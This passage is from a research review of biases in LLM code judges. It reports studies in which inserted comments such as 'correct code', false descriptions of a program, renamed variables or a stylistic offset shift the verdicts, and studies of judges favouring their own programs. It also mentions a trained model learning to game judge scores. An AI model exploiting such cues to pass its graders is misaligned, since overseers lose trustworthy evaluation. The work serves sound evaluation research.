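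The exact wording may matter a lot, because the comment contains one of the two verdicts that the prompt allows. The judge may repeat a word it has just read, or it may treat the comment as a label left by an earlier grader. Moon and colleagues show one faulty program that a judge first rejected, then accepted once the comment was added. The judge's reasoning about the code was sound, but its verdict didn't follow from it. That fits a shortcut at the final step better than a misreading of the program, though it is a single case. One could test this by changing the verdict words to "accept" and "reject", or the comment to "works as intended", and seeing whether the effect shrinks.

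### Claims about the author

The results for expert comments make it more plausible that wording matters. Moon and colleagues wrote ten versions of the comment and picked one at random for each program. All ten promise success as well as expertise. One says that the code comes from an expert and "guarantees a correct solution". These are stronger claims of correctness than "correct code", yet they changed accuracy by only 1.7 points on average, and never by more than 5.6. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned slightly towards "correct" in most cases, and the other judges showed no consistent direction.

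Comments attributing the code to a beginner had about three times the effect and made judges stricter in 95% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct programs fell most on JavaScript, from 67.2% to 48.4%. GPT-4o-mini's fell by 12.6 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the language.

These comments also include warnings that the code may fail, such as "it might not work as intended", so they do not isolate the effect of the author's inexperience on the judge. A comment that gave only the author's experience would isolate it. The asymmetry is reasonable for real code, because anyone can boast, but people seldom volunteer that their code may be broken unless they have some reason to think so. A judge that has learned this would give more weight to warnings than to boasts. But Moon and colleagues added the same warnings to correct and incorrect programs, so in their experiment the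 warnings carried no information about correctness and the shift is bias.

### Comments that misdescribe the program

Moon and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini each problem and program and asked it to write comments that misdescribe the code while reusing a term or two from the problem. Three of the researchers then checked that the code had not changed. The comments look relevant, which makes them harder to dismiss than a general boast.

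Suppose the overlap check in `merge_ranges` had the comment "ranges that only share an endpoint stay separate". The task is to merge such ranges, and the code does so because it compares the endpoints with `<=`. A judge that relies on the comment instead of checking the operator will report a bug that isn't there.

Wrong descriptions often led the judges to reject correct programs. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs fell by 22.4 to 26.7 points across the five languages, more than under any of the other five cues. Accuracy on incorrect programs usually rose, because the judges rejected more programs of both kinds. In Python, d′ also fell for five of the six judges, by 0.16 to 0.35. Each of these drops alone is within or close to what chance could produce, but together they suggest that wrong descriptions make judges somewhat worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, as well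 as stricter.

In one published example, the judge's reasoning differs from the "correct code" case. The program finds the smallest capacity among five means of transport and uses it to work out how long a group needs to travel through six cities. The judge accepted the program when it had no comments. When the wrong description was added, the judge included it in its analysis and used it to justify rejecting the program. The comment therefore seems to have changed how the judge interpreted the code, and not just its final answer.

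Moon and colleagues note that the larger models lost more accuracy to wrong descriptions than the smaller ones, with an average change of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring the change in points understates the effect on Llama, which accepted only 12.0% of the correct Python programs before the comments were added and so couldn't lose more than 12 points on them. Its acceptance rate fell to 2.0%, a drop of five-sixths, while GPT-4o's fell by less than a third.

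Models make a similar mistake when they are not judging code. *CodeCrash*, a test of 17 models on 1,279 questions about code, includes tasks in which the model must predict a program's output. Misleading text lowered performance on these tasks by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. Models trained to reason at length before answering were more robust. A judge does something similar when it traces a program without running it, so judges that trust comments probably do so partly because reading English is easier than following the code.

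In the 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues added misleading comments to their tests and report that all the models were sensitive to them. Their judges include reasoning models from 2025, so this is the best sign that the effect isn't limited to the older models that Moon and colleagues tested.

### Labels outside the code

Two of the notes that Zhao and colleagues put in the judge's prompt also describe one answer more favorably than the other. One called the first answer "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second "the original, unrefined draft". Another described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative. Like the verbosity note, the tone note tests the effect of describing a property, not the effect of the property itself.

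The table gives results for the code-writing task. The last column is the share of verdicts that favour the first answer, averaged over the two placements of the correct answer.

| Judge | Note | Accuracy, first answer correct | Accuracy, second answer correct | Chose first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined | 76.7% | 65.5% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | Confident tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 55% |
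| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Refined | 86.9% | 16.8% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92% |

Either note raises accuracy when the correct answer comes first and lowers it by about as much when the correct answer comes second. Qwen3-4B's mean accuracy over the two placements stayed between 71% and 72% in all three conditions, so the notes changed its preference but not its ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was close to guessing even without a note, with a mean of 53%, and it hardly used the code once it had a label.

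On code repair, the "refined" note raised Qwen3-4B's share of verdicts for the first answer from 49% to 52% on easy pairs, but from 44% to 62% on pairs that strong judges find hard. Here too, the note influenced the judge mainly when the better answer wasn't clear from the code. On test writing, the note barely changed Qwen3-4B's preference, so the effect also depends on the task.

Zhao and colleagues report similar gains for the proprietary GPT judge when the correct answer comes first, from 80.0% to 89.2% for "refined" and 88.9% for tone. Neither these gains nor GPT's drop under the verbosity note should count as separate evidence, because on the code-writing task GPT's change from its own baseline is identical to Qwen3-4B's, to two decimal places, for all eleven notes. Two different models would not produce that match by chance.

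A note in the judge's prompt also deserves more trust than a comment in the code, because the comment comes from whoever wrote the program and wants it accepted, while the note appears to come from the person running the evaluation. If that person truthfully says that one patch corrects the other, it is sensible to prefer the corrected patch when the code is hard to assess. But it is a mistake to let the note outweigh a visible bug, as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B apparently did. The source of a claim could also help explain why a note linking the first answer to an expert handbook raised that model's preference for it from 58% to 77%, while the expert comments in Moon and colleagues' programs had almost no effect. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different judges.

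### More comments, fewer comments and none

If judges scored code higher just for having comments, a model trained on their scores could learn to comment every line. Faros AI tested most directly whether judges do this. It changed only the comments in failed patches and scored the patches again on its scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the patch | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Neutral comments added, including some that repeat wording from the task | −0.009 |
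| Persuasive comments added, claiming that the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Original comments removed | −0.006 |

None of these changes differs reliably from zero, and the largest is less than a seventh of the difference that Faros treats as a tie. Adding comments and removing them both lowered the score slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward comments. Models whose failed patches scored higher than expected wrote more comments (a correlation of 0.50), but this correlation is as misleading as the one for logging.

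Faros again left out working patches. It also doesn't report separate scores for plain descriptions and for comments that echo the task, though the two could have opposite effects.

In the edit from Mittal and colleagues mentioned earlier, the judge chose the more robust version, which had fewer comments than the developer's choice. This points away from a preference for comments, but the judge's choice may have depended only on robustness. Judges also gave less weight than developers did to "Explicitness and Clarity", both across all the edits and across the code completions. That criterion covers much more than comments, such as whether the code writes out the first case of a calculation. The study therefore gives no evidence that judges overvalue comments, but it doesn't measure their preference for comments separately.

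No published experiment seems to have varied docstrings alone, or added neutral comments step by step to see where scores start to change. A docstring test would take correct and incorrect programs and compare three versions of each: one with no docstring, one whose docstring only restates the function's name, and one whose docstring gives useful information about the inputs and result. On a correctness prompt, all three versions should get the same verdict unless the docstring changes what the program does, as it can in Python when other code reads it. On a maintainability prompt, the useful docstring should raise the score and the one that restates the name should add little. The gap between those two scores would show whether the judge's score depends on the docstring's content or only on its presence.

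### Comments as evidence

A judge that ignored comments would not be misled by false claims in them, but it would also lose information. For example, the longer version of `merge_ranges` has a comment about sorting, which a judge can check against the code. If the author had forgotten to sort, the comment would make the omission easier to spot. Comments in generated code can also show how the model interpreted the task.

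Jiang and colleagues gave twelve judges the same pairs of programs with and without comments. Average accuracy was 70.3% with comments and 69.3% without. Ten judges did worse without them. The two RM-R1 judges lost the most, 3.1 and 2.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.6. QwQ and Claude Sonnet 4 did better without comments, by 0.5 and 1.3 points.

Jiang and colleagues call the average decline of one point significant, but it is small, and it varied with the model that wrote the code. Removing comments lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3 on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.3 on those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where half of the judges did better without them. Some models may write more informative comments than others, or more misleading ones. The text around the code helped about as much as the comments did, and average accuracy was 71.4% when judges saw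 the full response, including any explanation outside the program.

Jiang and colleagues removed the comments from both programs in each pair, so this experiment measured whether comments help a judge find the better program. It did not test whether a judge is biased toward a commented program over an uncommented one. Comments could improve a judge's accuracy on average and still give an unfair advantage to programs that have more of them.

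The result suggests that deleting comments before judging would lower these judges' accuracy on contest programs by about one point. Deletion would remove "correct code" and the wrong descriptions along with every other comment, so it would be worthwhile if many programs contained false claims, but not if nearly all the comments were accurate. It would make no sense for a judge of readability, since comments are part of what that judge has to assess.

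### Why the experiments disagree

Moon and colleagues found that a claim of correctness could change verdicts by tens of percentage points, while Faros AI found that persuasive comments barely changed scores. Faros tested only failed patches, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since Moon and colleagues' judges gave undeserved credit to incorrect programs too. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a small change in a judge's assessment can flip a yes-or-no verdict on a program near the threshold but would hardly change an average score.

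The results conflict much less when comments of similar form are compared. Faros's persuasive comments and the expert comments both vouch for the code in full sentences, and both had little effect. The large effect came from a two-word comment that contained one of the verdicts the judge was allowed to give, and Faros didn't test anything like it.

The judge's instructions probably matter too, as they did for padded code. The words "correct code" directly answer a prompt that asks only whether the code is correct, but a general assurance gives the judge little help in marking any single item on the Faros checklist. If this explanation is right, even the words "correct code" would have little effect under a checklist. A false comment about a specific requirement could still mislead the judge, because it would bear on one of the items.

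The length and context of the code may also affect how much a comment sways the judge, but the net effect of size is unclear. Moon and colleagues' Python programs averaged only 346 characters, and the inserted comment was the only English explanation in the code. One more comment should stand out less in a repository patch, which may already contain comments and is shown to the judge beside a list of requirements. But a large patch is also harder for a judge to trace than a short program, and Zhao and colleagues' results on hard pairs suggest that judges rely more on labels when the code is difficult.

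The age of the judges is the weakest of these explanations on present evidence. Moon and colleagues' judges are old, and *CodeCrash* gives some reason to expect reasoning models to do better. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest of the six, shifted about as much as GPT-4o after the claim of correctness, and Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models were also sensitive to misleading comments. Faros doesn't name its judge models, so we can't tell whether they are newer or stronger than the ones that failed elsewhere.

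One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would insert the two-word claim, the expert comments and the wrong descriptions into both contest programs and repository patches, then have one current judge score every version twice, once with a plain correctness prompt and once with a checklist.

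## Preference for familiar names, idioms and structure

A developer can delete comments before a judge sees the code, but every program needs names and a structure, and some choices are more customary than others. An idiom is a customary way of writing a given operation in a programming language. For example, this line of Python collects the names of all active users:

```python
names = [user.name for user in users if user.active]
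```

A loop with a counter does the same job:

```python
names = []
i = 0
while i < len(users):
    if users[i].active:
        names.append(users[i].name)
    i += 1
```

If `users` is a list, both versions produce the same `names`, so a judge scoring correctness should give them the same score. Most Python programmers would write the first version and find it quicker to read, so a judge scoring readability can reasonably prefer it.

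### The familiarity hypothesis

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a judge gives higher scores to text that it finds more predictable. Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token tᵢ a probability p given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

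A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 10 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is only a rough measure of how idiomatic code is, because a clumsy loop made of routine steps can also be easy to predict.

The hypothesis that judges prefer familiar code comes from work on ordinary text. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) introduced the term "familiarity bias" to describe how GPT-4 scored summaries. The summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower average perplexity than those human experts rated highest, and the ones it marked down had higher perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model and human choices between pairs of chat answers. Four of the six judges in its main analysis favoured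 the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and for most judges it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had nine open models judge whether programs for contest problems would pass individual tests. Among the quarter of programs that a judge found most predictable, judges wrongly passed failing programs 1.48 times as often when they had written them as when an unrelated model had. Predictability therefore doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own code. The comparison doesn't show whether judges also give undeserved credit to predictable code by other authors.

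### Random variable names

Moon and colleagues tested the effect of names by replacing every variable and parameter name with a string of 24 random letters. In Python, all six judges accepted more programs after the change, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply scored familiar code higher. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge (Python) | Correct programs accepted, original names | Correct programs accepted, random names | Incorrect programs accepted, original names | Incorrect programs accepted, random names | Change in d′ |
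|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 87.3% | 36.9% | 44.6% | −0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 84.3% | 36.5% | 48.2% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 73.0% | 19.3% | 31.0% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 18.1% | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% | 43.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 19.0% | 5.3% | 7.2% | +0.14 |

Across all five languages, random names made the judges more likely to rate programs "correct" in 80% of cases, and changed accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Most of this is a shift in the judges' threshold for "correct", but some judges probably also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Claude's d′, a measure of that ability, fell in every language, by 0.10 to 0.27.

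Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 characters, testing only Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code. One-letter names made Gemini stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length. One-letter names may have the opposite effect because single letters have customary roles, such as `i` for a position and `n` for a count, so a random one can suggest the wrong role. A random pair of letters usually suggests no role.

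Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. Long names also make the program longer, which may contribute to the effect, since adding unused functions also made Gemini more lenient. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because two-letter names add little or nothing to a program's length.

The result rules out the simple idea that judges reward names a programmer would find familiar. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they reward code with low perplexity. A random name is very hard to predict when it first appears, but the model can copy it each time it appears again. Since a 24-letter random string takes up many tokens, a program that repeats each name many times contains long stretches that are easy to predict, and its perplexity may be lower than the random names suggest. Moon and colleagues didn't measure perplexity,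 so their experiment can't settle whether judges reward it when it's low.

### Taste or lost comprehension

Judges may also accept more renamed programs because renaming makes bugs harder to detect. A name like `total_sum` indicates what a variable should hold, and without it the judge may miss that the code puts something else there. For five of the six judges in the table, acceptance rose more for incorrect programs than for correct ones, as one would expect if they were missing bugs. Moon and colleagues also published a case in which, unlike in their "correct code" example, the judge made a mistake in its reasoning about the program itself after the renaming.

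Renaming variables can reduce comprehension even in much newer models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CruxEval, which tests whether models can work out what short Python functions do when they run. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to about 76.4% when the researchers renamed the variables, and about as far when they restructured the code without changing its meaning. Gemini 3 Pro was more robust, and most models lost little. As in *CodeCrash*, the models were tracing code rather than judging it.

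Judges' poorer understanding of the code doesn't explain why they also accepted more of the correct programs, unless they tend to say "correct" when unsure. An older experiment found that acceptance of correct code fell instead. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, took 332 functions that passed their tests and that both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had judged correct. They made one small edit to each that preserved its behaviour, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping the branches of a condition, reordering independent statements or renaming a variable. GPT-4 then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

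The changed verdicts show how unstable the judge's scoring was, but not that it was biased against the edited versions. Every function started with the verdict "correct", so a verdict could only change to "incorrect". Some of these functions would also have been close to the judge's threshold, and judging the unedited code again might have reversed some verdicts. Crupi and colleagues pooled the edits, so the figures don't isolate the effect of changing loops or names.

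Making both candidates in a comparison equally unfamiliar can help separate a judge's preference for familiar code from its ability to interpret code. If the judge only penalizes unusual code, both scores should fall by about the same amount and the ranking should hold. If it can no longer interpret the code correctly, it may choose the wrong program. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models this way by minifying both Python answers, which shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces. Leading reward models lost accuracy on the group of edits that includes minification. But that group also includes edits designed to mislead, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better answer, so the pooled loss can't be attributed to unfamiliar names.

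### Human-written code and explicit structure

Crupi and colleagues suggest that judges undervalue human code because it looks less natural to them than code by language models. For Java, they counted "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, then subtracted the test result from the judge's verdict. The average difference over eight judges was −0.37 for human code and positive for every model's code.

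This comparison doesn't establish a preference. The human functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, so a judge could only underrate them, whereas it can only overrate a program that fails its tests. A judge that guessed at random would have an average error of about −0.5 on correct programs and +0.5 on incorrect ones, without preferring either kind of author. A fair comparison would use human and model programs that solve the same problems and are equally often correct.

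Mittal and colleagues describe a case where judges and a developer disagreed about structure. The task was to count, for each day, how many consecutive previous days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One completion handled every day in a single loop. The other set the first day's result explicitly and started the loop on the second day. Of the eight judges that made the same choice regardless of the order in which the completions appeared, five chose the single loop. The developer chose the version that set the first day's result separately.

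Across code completions, the judges as a group also gave "Functional and Logical Alignment" more weight than developers did, and that criterion favoured the single loop in this example. The difference may reflect a preference for compact, standard control flow or greater concern with whether the code works. Mittal and colleagues didn't measure how familiar either structure was to the judges.

### Scores for patches that pass no tests

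Faros AI looked for a preference for whole coding styles by examining the scores of failed patches. The average score of one source's failed patches can be written as

average score = q + b

where q is the credit the patches deserve for how close they come to working, and b is the style offset, a stable amount by which the judge over- or under-scores code from that source because of how it is written. Random scoring errors tend to cancel over many tasks, but b does not. If q is about the same for two sources, a difference in their average scores must come from b.

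Faros began with 217 tasks that seven models had all attempted, taken from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code repositories. Average scores on failed patches ranged from 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of that spread was justified because stronger models' failed patches are often closer to correct, so Faros kept only the patches that passed none of the task's tests. In this group, a model that had solved 16% of the tasks had the highest average, 0.86. A model that had solved 33% scored lower, even though human reviewers thought its failed patches looked closer to valid solutions.

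Faros then repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, with patches from 15 coding harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that lets it search files, edit code and run commands. Among patches that passed no tests, the average scores of different submissions differed by up to 0.35, and the effect appeared in every repository. For two base models, Faros could also compare failed patches from different harnesses. The table shows each group's average score.

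| Harness | Patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Patches by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Tools | 0.62 | not reported |
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |

For each model, the highest and lowest averages differ by 0.21. Faros attributes the gap to style because the model is the same. But a harness also affects which files the model reads and whether it tests its work, so the harness can change how close a failed patch comes to working. The averages also include patches that passed some of their tests.

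A further comparison used four current systems that had solved between 58% and 68% of the tasks. Their average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.10, with a system that had solved 60% scoring highest and one that had solved 66% scoring lowest. This gap is smaller than in the harness comparison, but it is better evidence for a style offset because the systems were similarly capable. It is also larger than 0.07, the difference below which Faros treats two scores as tied.

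### How much of the gap is style

Two models' failed patches come from different sets of tasks. On 217 tasks, a model that solves 16% fails about 182, and one that solves 33% fails about 145, so the stronger model solved at least 37 of the tasks that the weaker one failed. If those tasks are easier, a failed attempt at them may satisfy more of the checklist, which would raise the weaker model's average without any bias in the judge. Comparing only the tasks that both models failed would remove this problem, but Faros doesn't report doing so.

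Patches that pass no tests can also differ in quality. One may have a single fault that breaks everything, while another may be based on a misunderstanding of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, Faros found that mechanical faults such as broken imports accounted for only about 1% of the high-scoring failures. Some of the high scores may still have been deserved, because that check doesn't detect other near misses, or correct patches that failed only because of flawed tests like those OpenAI found in Verified.

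After ruling out comments, logging and error handling with the experiments described earlier, Faros concludes that the judge responds to the overall structure and idiom of the code, including how a model divides up the logic and which abstractions it chooses. Faros acknowledges that this is an inference and that its experiments never isolated structure. Differences in the tasks and in how close the patches came to working also remain possible explanations.

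A direct test would be to rewrite one model's failed patches in another model's style, keep the same fault, and score both versions. If the score moved towards the other model's average, structure would be a cause. This is harder than adding log lines, because rewriting a patch could easily repair the fault or introduce a new one.

The size of the problem depends on how people use the scores. A leaderboard averages scores over many tasks, so each model's offset remains in its final score. When a judge picks among several patches that one model wrote for one task, the candidates share roughly the same offset, so it cancels out. Faros reports that this kind of selection was much less sensitive to style. In support, it says only that it "found performance at chance level", which could describe either the influence of style or the quality of the selection. Offsets also matter less when models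 differ greatly in ability. In earlier validation, Faros found a rank correlation of 0.94 between models' average scores on failed patches and their true capability.

All of this comes from a vendor's study of its own product. The effect persisted when Faros changed the judge model and the scoring scale, but that isn't an independent replication. The closest outside evidence is *R2E-Gym* (2025), which trained models to pick the correct patch from 26 attempts without running the code. They succeeded on 42.8% of problems when given the patch and the agent's record of thoughts and actions, and on 37.6% when given the patch alone. The paper takes this as a sign that such models can rely on heuristics, but the record may also contain useful evidence, such as the output of tests the agent ran. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also warns that scoring patches without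 running them can be sensitive to stylistic patterns, but it mentions this as background and doesn't measure it.

### Accuracy on code from different models

Jiang and colleagues found that judges' accuracy on CodeJudgeBench depends on which model wrote the code. With code and comments visible, twelve judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

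These figures don't show that judges prefer Claude's style. Both programs in a pair come from the same model, so a bonus for that model's style would cancel out, and accuracy measures only how well the judge separates the model's good programs from its bad ones. A test for a style preference would need pairs of programs from different models, with both programs correct or both incorrect.

The problems also differ between the sets. A problem entered a model's set only if that model had produced both a correct and an incorrect answer to it. A stronger model's set therefore tends to leave out easy problems, because the model always solves them, and the mistakes that remain in the set may be subtler.

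The judges' ranking also changed, which difficulty doesn't obviously explain. QwQ, an open reasoning model, ranked second of the twelve on Claude's programs, with 88.2%, but tied for sixth on Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with 61.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence judges, as well as correctness. Some judges may also do better than others on hard problems. The Gemini 2.5 Pro set has only 256 pairs, so small differences in rank could be due to chance.

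### Programming styles and languages

None of these experiments compares functional code, which builds results by applying and combining functions, with imperative code, which changes variables step by step. Crupi and colleagues' loop edits come closest, but both kinds of loop are imperative. The experiments also don't compare library calls with handwritten equivalents.

The evidence on programming languages mostly covers common ones. Moon and colleagues' six cues together changed accuracy by an average of 7.4 points in C++ and 8.0 in Python, with Java, JavaScript and Go in between. *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with human scores for 450 completions. The correlation ranged from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. This suggests that the judge ranked Python completions more reliably, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the judge favoured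 Python.

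## Preference for code the judge itself wrote

A judge writes code in the idioms it knows best, so a preference for familiar code would also favour its own. Self-preference is the narrower claim that a judge scores its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from others. The idea that models do this because they recognise their own writing dates to 2024, when *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng) tested models as judges of news summaries. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them, according to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025). But summaries can't be checked with a test suite, so the summaries a model preferred may have been better.

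### Rival explanations

When a judge picks its own version of `merge_ranges` over another model's, its version may be better. Strong models write good code, so a fair judge that is also a strong programmer will often choose its own code. To rule this out, researchers can run the tests and keep only the pairs in which the judge's program fails and the other passes, so that any vote for the judge's program is wrong.

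A judge can vote for its own failing program over a correct one without favoring its own code. It may have misread the task and believed that ranges sharing only an endpoint should stay separate, so it wrote `<` where the program needs `<=`. If it misreads the task the same way when judging, its own program will look right and the correct one wrong, but it would make the same error about anyone's program with that bug. Researchers can check this by replacing the judge's program with another model's failing program for the same task, ideally one with the same bug, and asking the judge again. If the judge's own program gets more votes than the substitute, only the difference points to self-preference.

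The third possibility is that the judge gives familiar code higher scores, whoever wrote it. Testing this requires code by another author that is as predictable to the judge as its own, or a rewrite that puts both programs in the same style. The comparison by Pombal and colleagues described earlier used the first method, and familiarity did not explain all the extra credit that judges gave their own failing programs.

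Code suits these comparisons because tests show which programs work. Researchers can then compare how often a judge accepts other models' failing programs with how often it accepts its own. For summaries or essays, a person or another model must judge which text is better, and may have preferences too.

### The bias coefficient

Crupi and colleagues measured self-preference with the same average difference between verdicts and test results that they used to compare human and model code. For a judge and a set of n programs by one author, this bias coefficient is

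bc = (Σ Jᵢ − Σ Oᵢ) / n

where Jᵢ is the judge's verdict on program i and Oᵢ is the test result, each counted as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A positive value means that the judge accepts more programs than pass. A value of zero doesn't mean that the judge is accurate, because wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections cancel out.

The table works through an invented judge that treats every author alike. It accepts 80% of correct programs and 40% of failing ones.

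| Author | Programs | Pass the tests | Correct programs accepted | Failing programs accepted | Bias coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 20 | 15 | 12 | 2 | (14 − 15) / 20 = −0.05 |
| Another model | 20 | 5 | 4 | 6 | (10 − 5) / 20 = +0.25 |
| Human | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 | (16 − 20) / 20 = −0.20 |

The coefficients differ only because the authors' pass rates differ. The problem with comparing human and model code therefore also affects comparisons between models.

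Crupi and colleagues calculated the coefficient for 184 Java problems, with eight models as both authors and judges. The next table covers the five judges they considered most reliable. The column for other models is an average calculated from their published values.

| Judge (Java) | Own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
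| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |

Three of the five models overrated their own code less than other models' code. Crupi and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4 favoured its own code. The difference was statistically significant, but they class its size as negligible. They report that the Python findings were consistent with this. They also had models rate summaries of code, compared those ratings with human ratings, and found no self-preference in that task.

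"Negligible" may understate the result for GPT-4. A gap of 0.15 means a net 15 extra acceptances per hundred programs, which could change a close ranking. GPT-4's programs don't seem to have been unusually easy to overrate, since the other four judges in the table gave them an average coefficient of 0.29, the same as they gave the other models' programs. The extra credit therefore seems specific to GPT-4 as a judge, though GPT-4 may be repeating its own mistakes as much as favouring its own work. It gave its second-highest coefficient, 0.35, to GPT-3.5, so any preference may extend to other models in its family.

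GPT-4 accepted 53% of the human-written functions, all of which work, and 72% of all passing Java functions, including those written by models. It must therefore have accepted correct code by models more often than correct code by humans. But the human solutions include hard problems, while the models' passing solutions tend to be for easier ones, so GPT-4 may have found the human code harder to check rather than less appealing.

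### Credit for failing programs

Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven open models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, judge their own answers against those of seven fixed opponents, including GPT-4o. The code task was MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with strengthened tests, and the other tasks were mathematics and factual questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

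On code, the models that solved more problems also chose their own programs more often (correlation 0.77). Much of this preference was justified, since these models were also more accurate judges (correlation 0.90). When the largest models preferred their own program and only one of the two worked, the working one was usually theirs.

The judges did worse when their own program failed and the opponent's passed. In these cases, large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B still chose their own program roughly 50% to 75% of the time, although they did so in under 40% of all comparisons. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. It is harmful, but it may not be self-preference, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem is likely to misjudge other solutions to it as well.

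Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. For each problem that the judge had failed, they replaced its program with failing programs by other models and kept the same passing opponent. If s(own) is the probability that the judge votes for its own failing program, and s(other) the probability that it votes for another model's, their measure is the average of

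Δs = s(own) − s(other)

over the problems. The table gives their results for code.

| Judge (MBPP+) | Problems the judge failed | Vote for own failing program | Excess over other models' failing programs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 107 | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 45.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72 | 25.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56 | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45 | 25.8% | 10.3 |
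| Llama 3.2 3B | 147 | 28.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 107 | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 37.8% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 38.7% | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 104 | 22.9% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65 | 41.0% | 8.4 |

On average, the judges gave their own failing program a 33% chance of winning. Poor judgment on hard problems explained most of that, leaving only about 4 points attributable to self-preference. That remainder was statistically significant for seven of the eleven judges and reached 8 to 10 points for the largest model in each family. The percentages before this adjustment are lower than those Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for some of the same models, so the two sets shouldn't be compared directly.

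The remaining excess could still come from repeated mistakes. Two programs can fail the same problem because of different bugs, and a judge may detect another model's bug but miss the one it tends to write. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and got consistent but noisier results. That check works best when the answer is a number or a letter. For code, a stricter version would pair programs that return the same wrong outputs on every test.

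The comparison can also subtract too much. If some of the substitutes come from the judge's own model family and the judge favours them too, the comparison will understate the preference. This matters for training because the judge and the policy often come from the same family.

### Results on other tasks

Code made up only part of the work by Roytburg and colleagues. Across nine datasets, they attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to judges' general difficulty with the questions. They also reran the 2024 news-summary tasks that gave rise to the idea of self-recognition, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 47% to 50% of the vote but gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more, so the rerun showed no favouritism.

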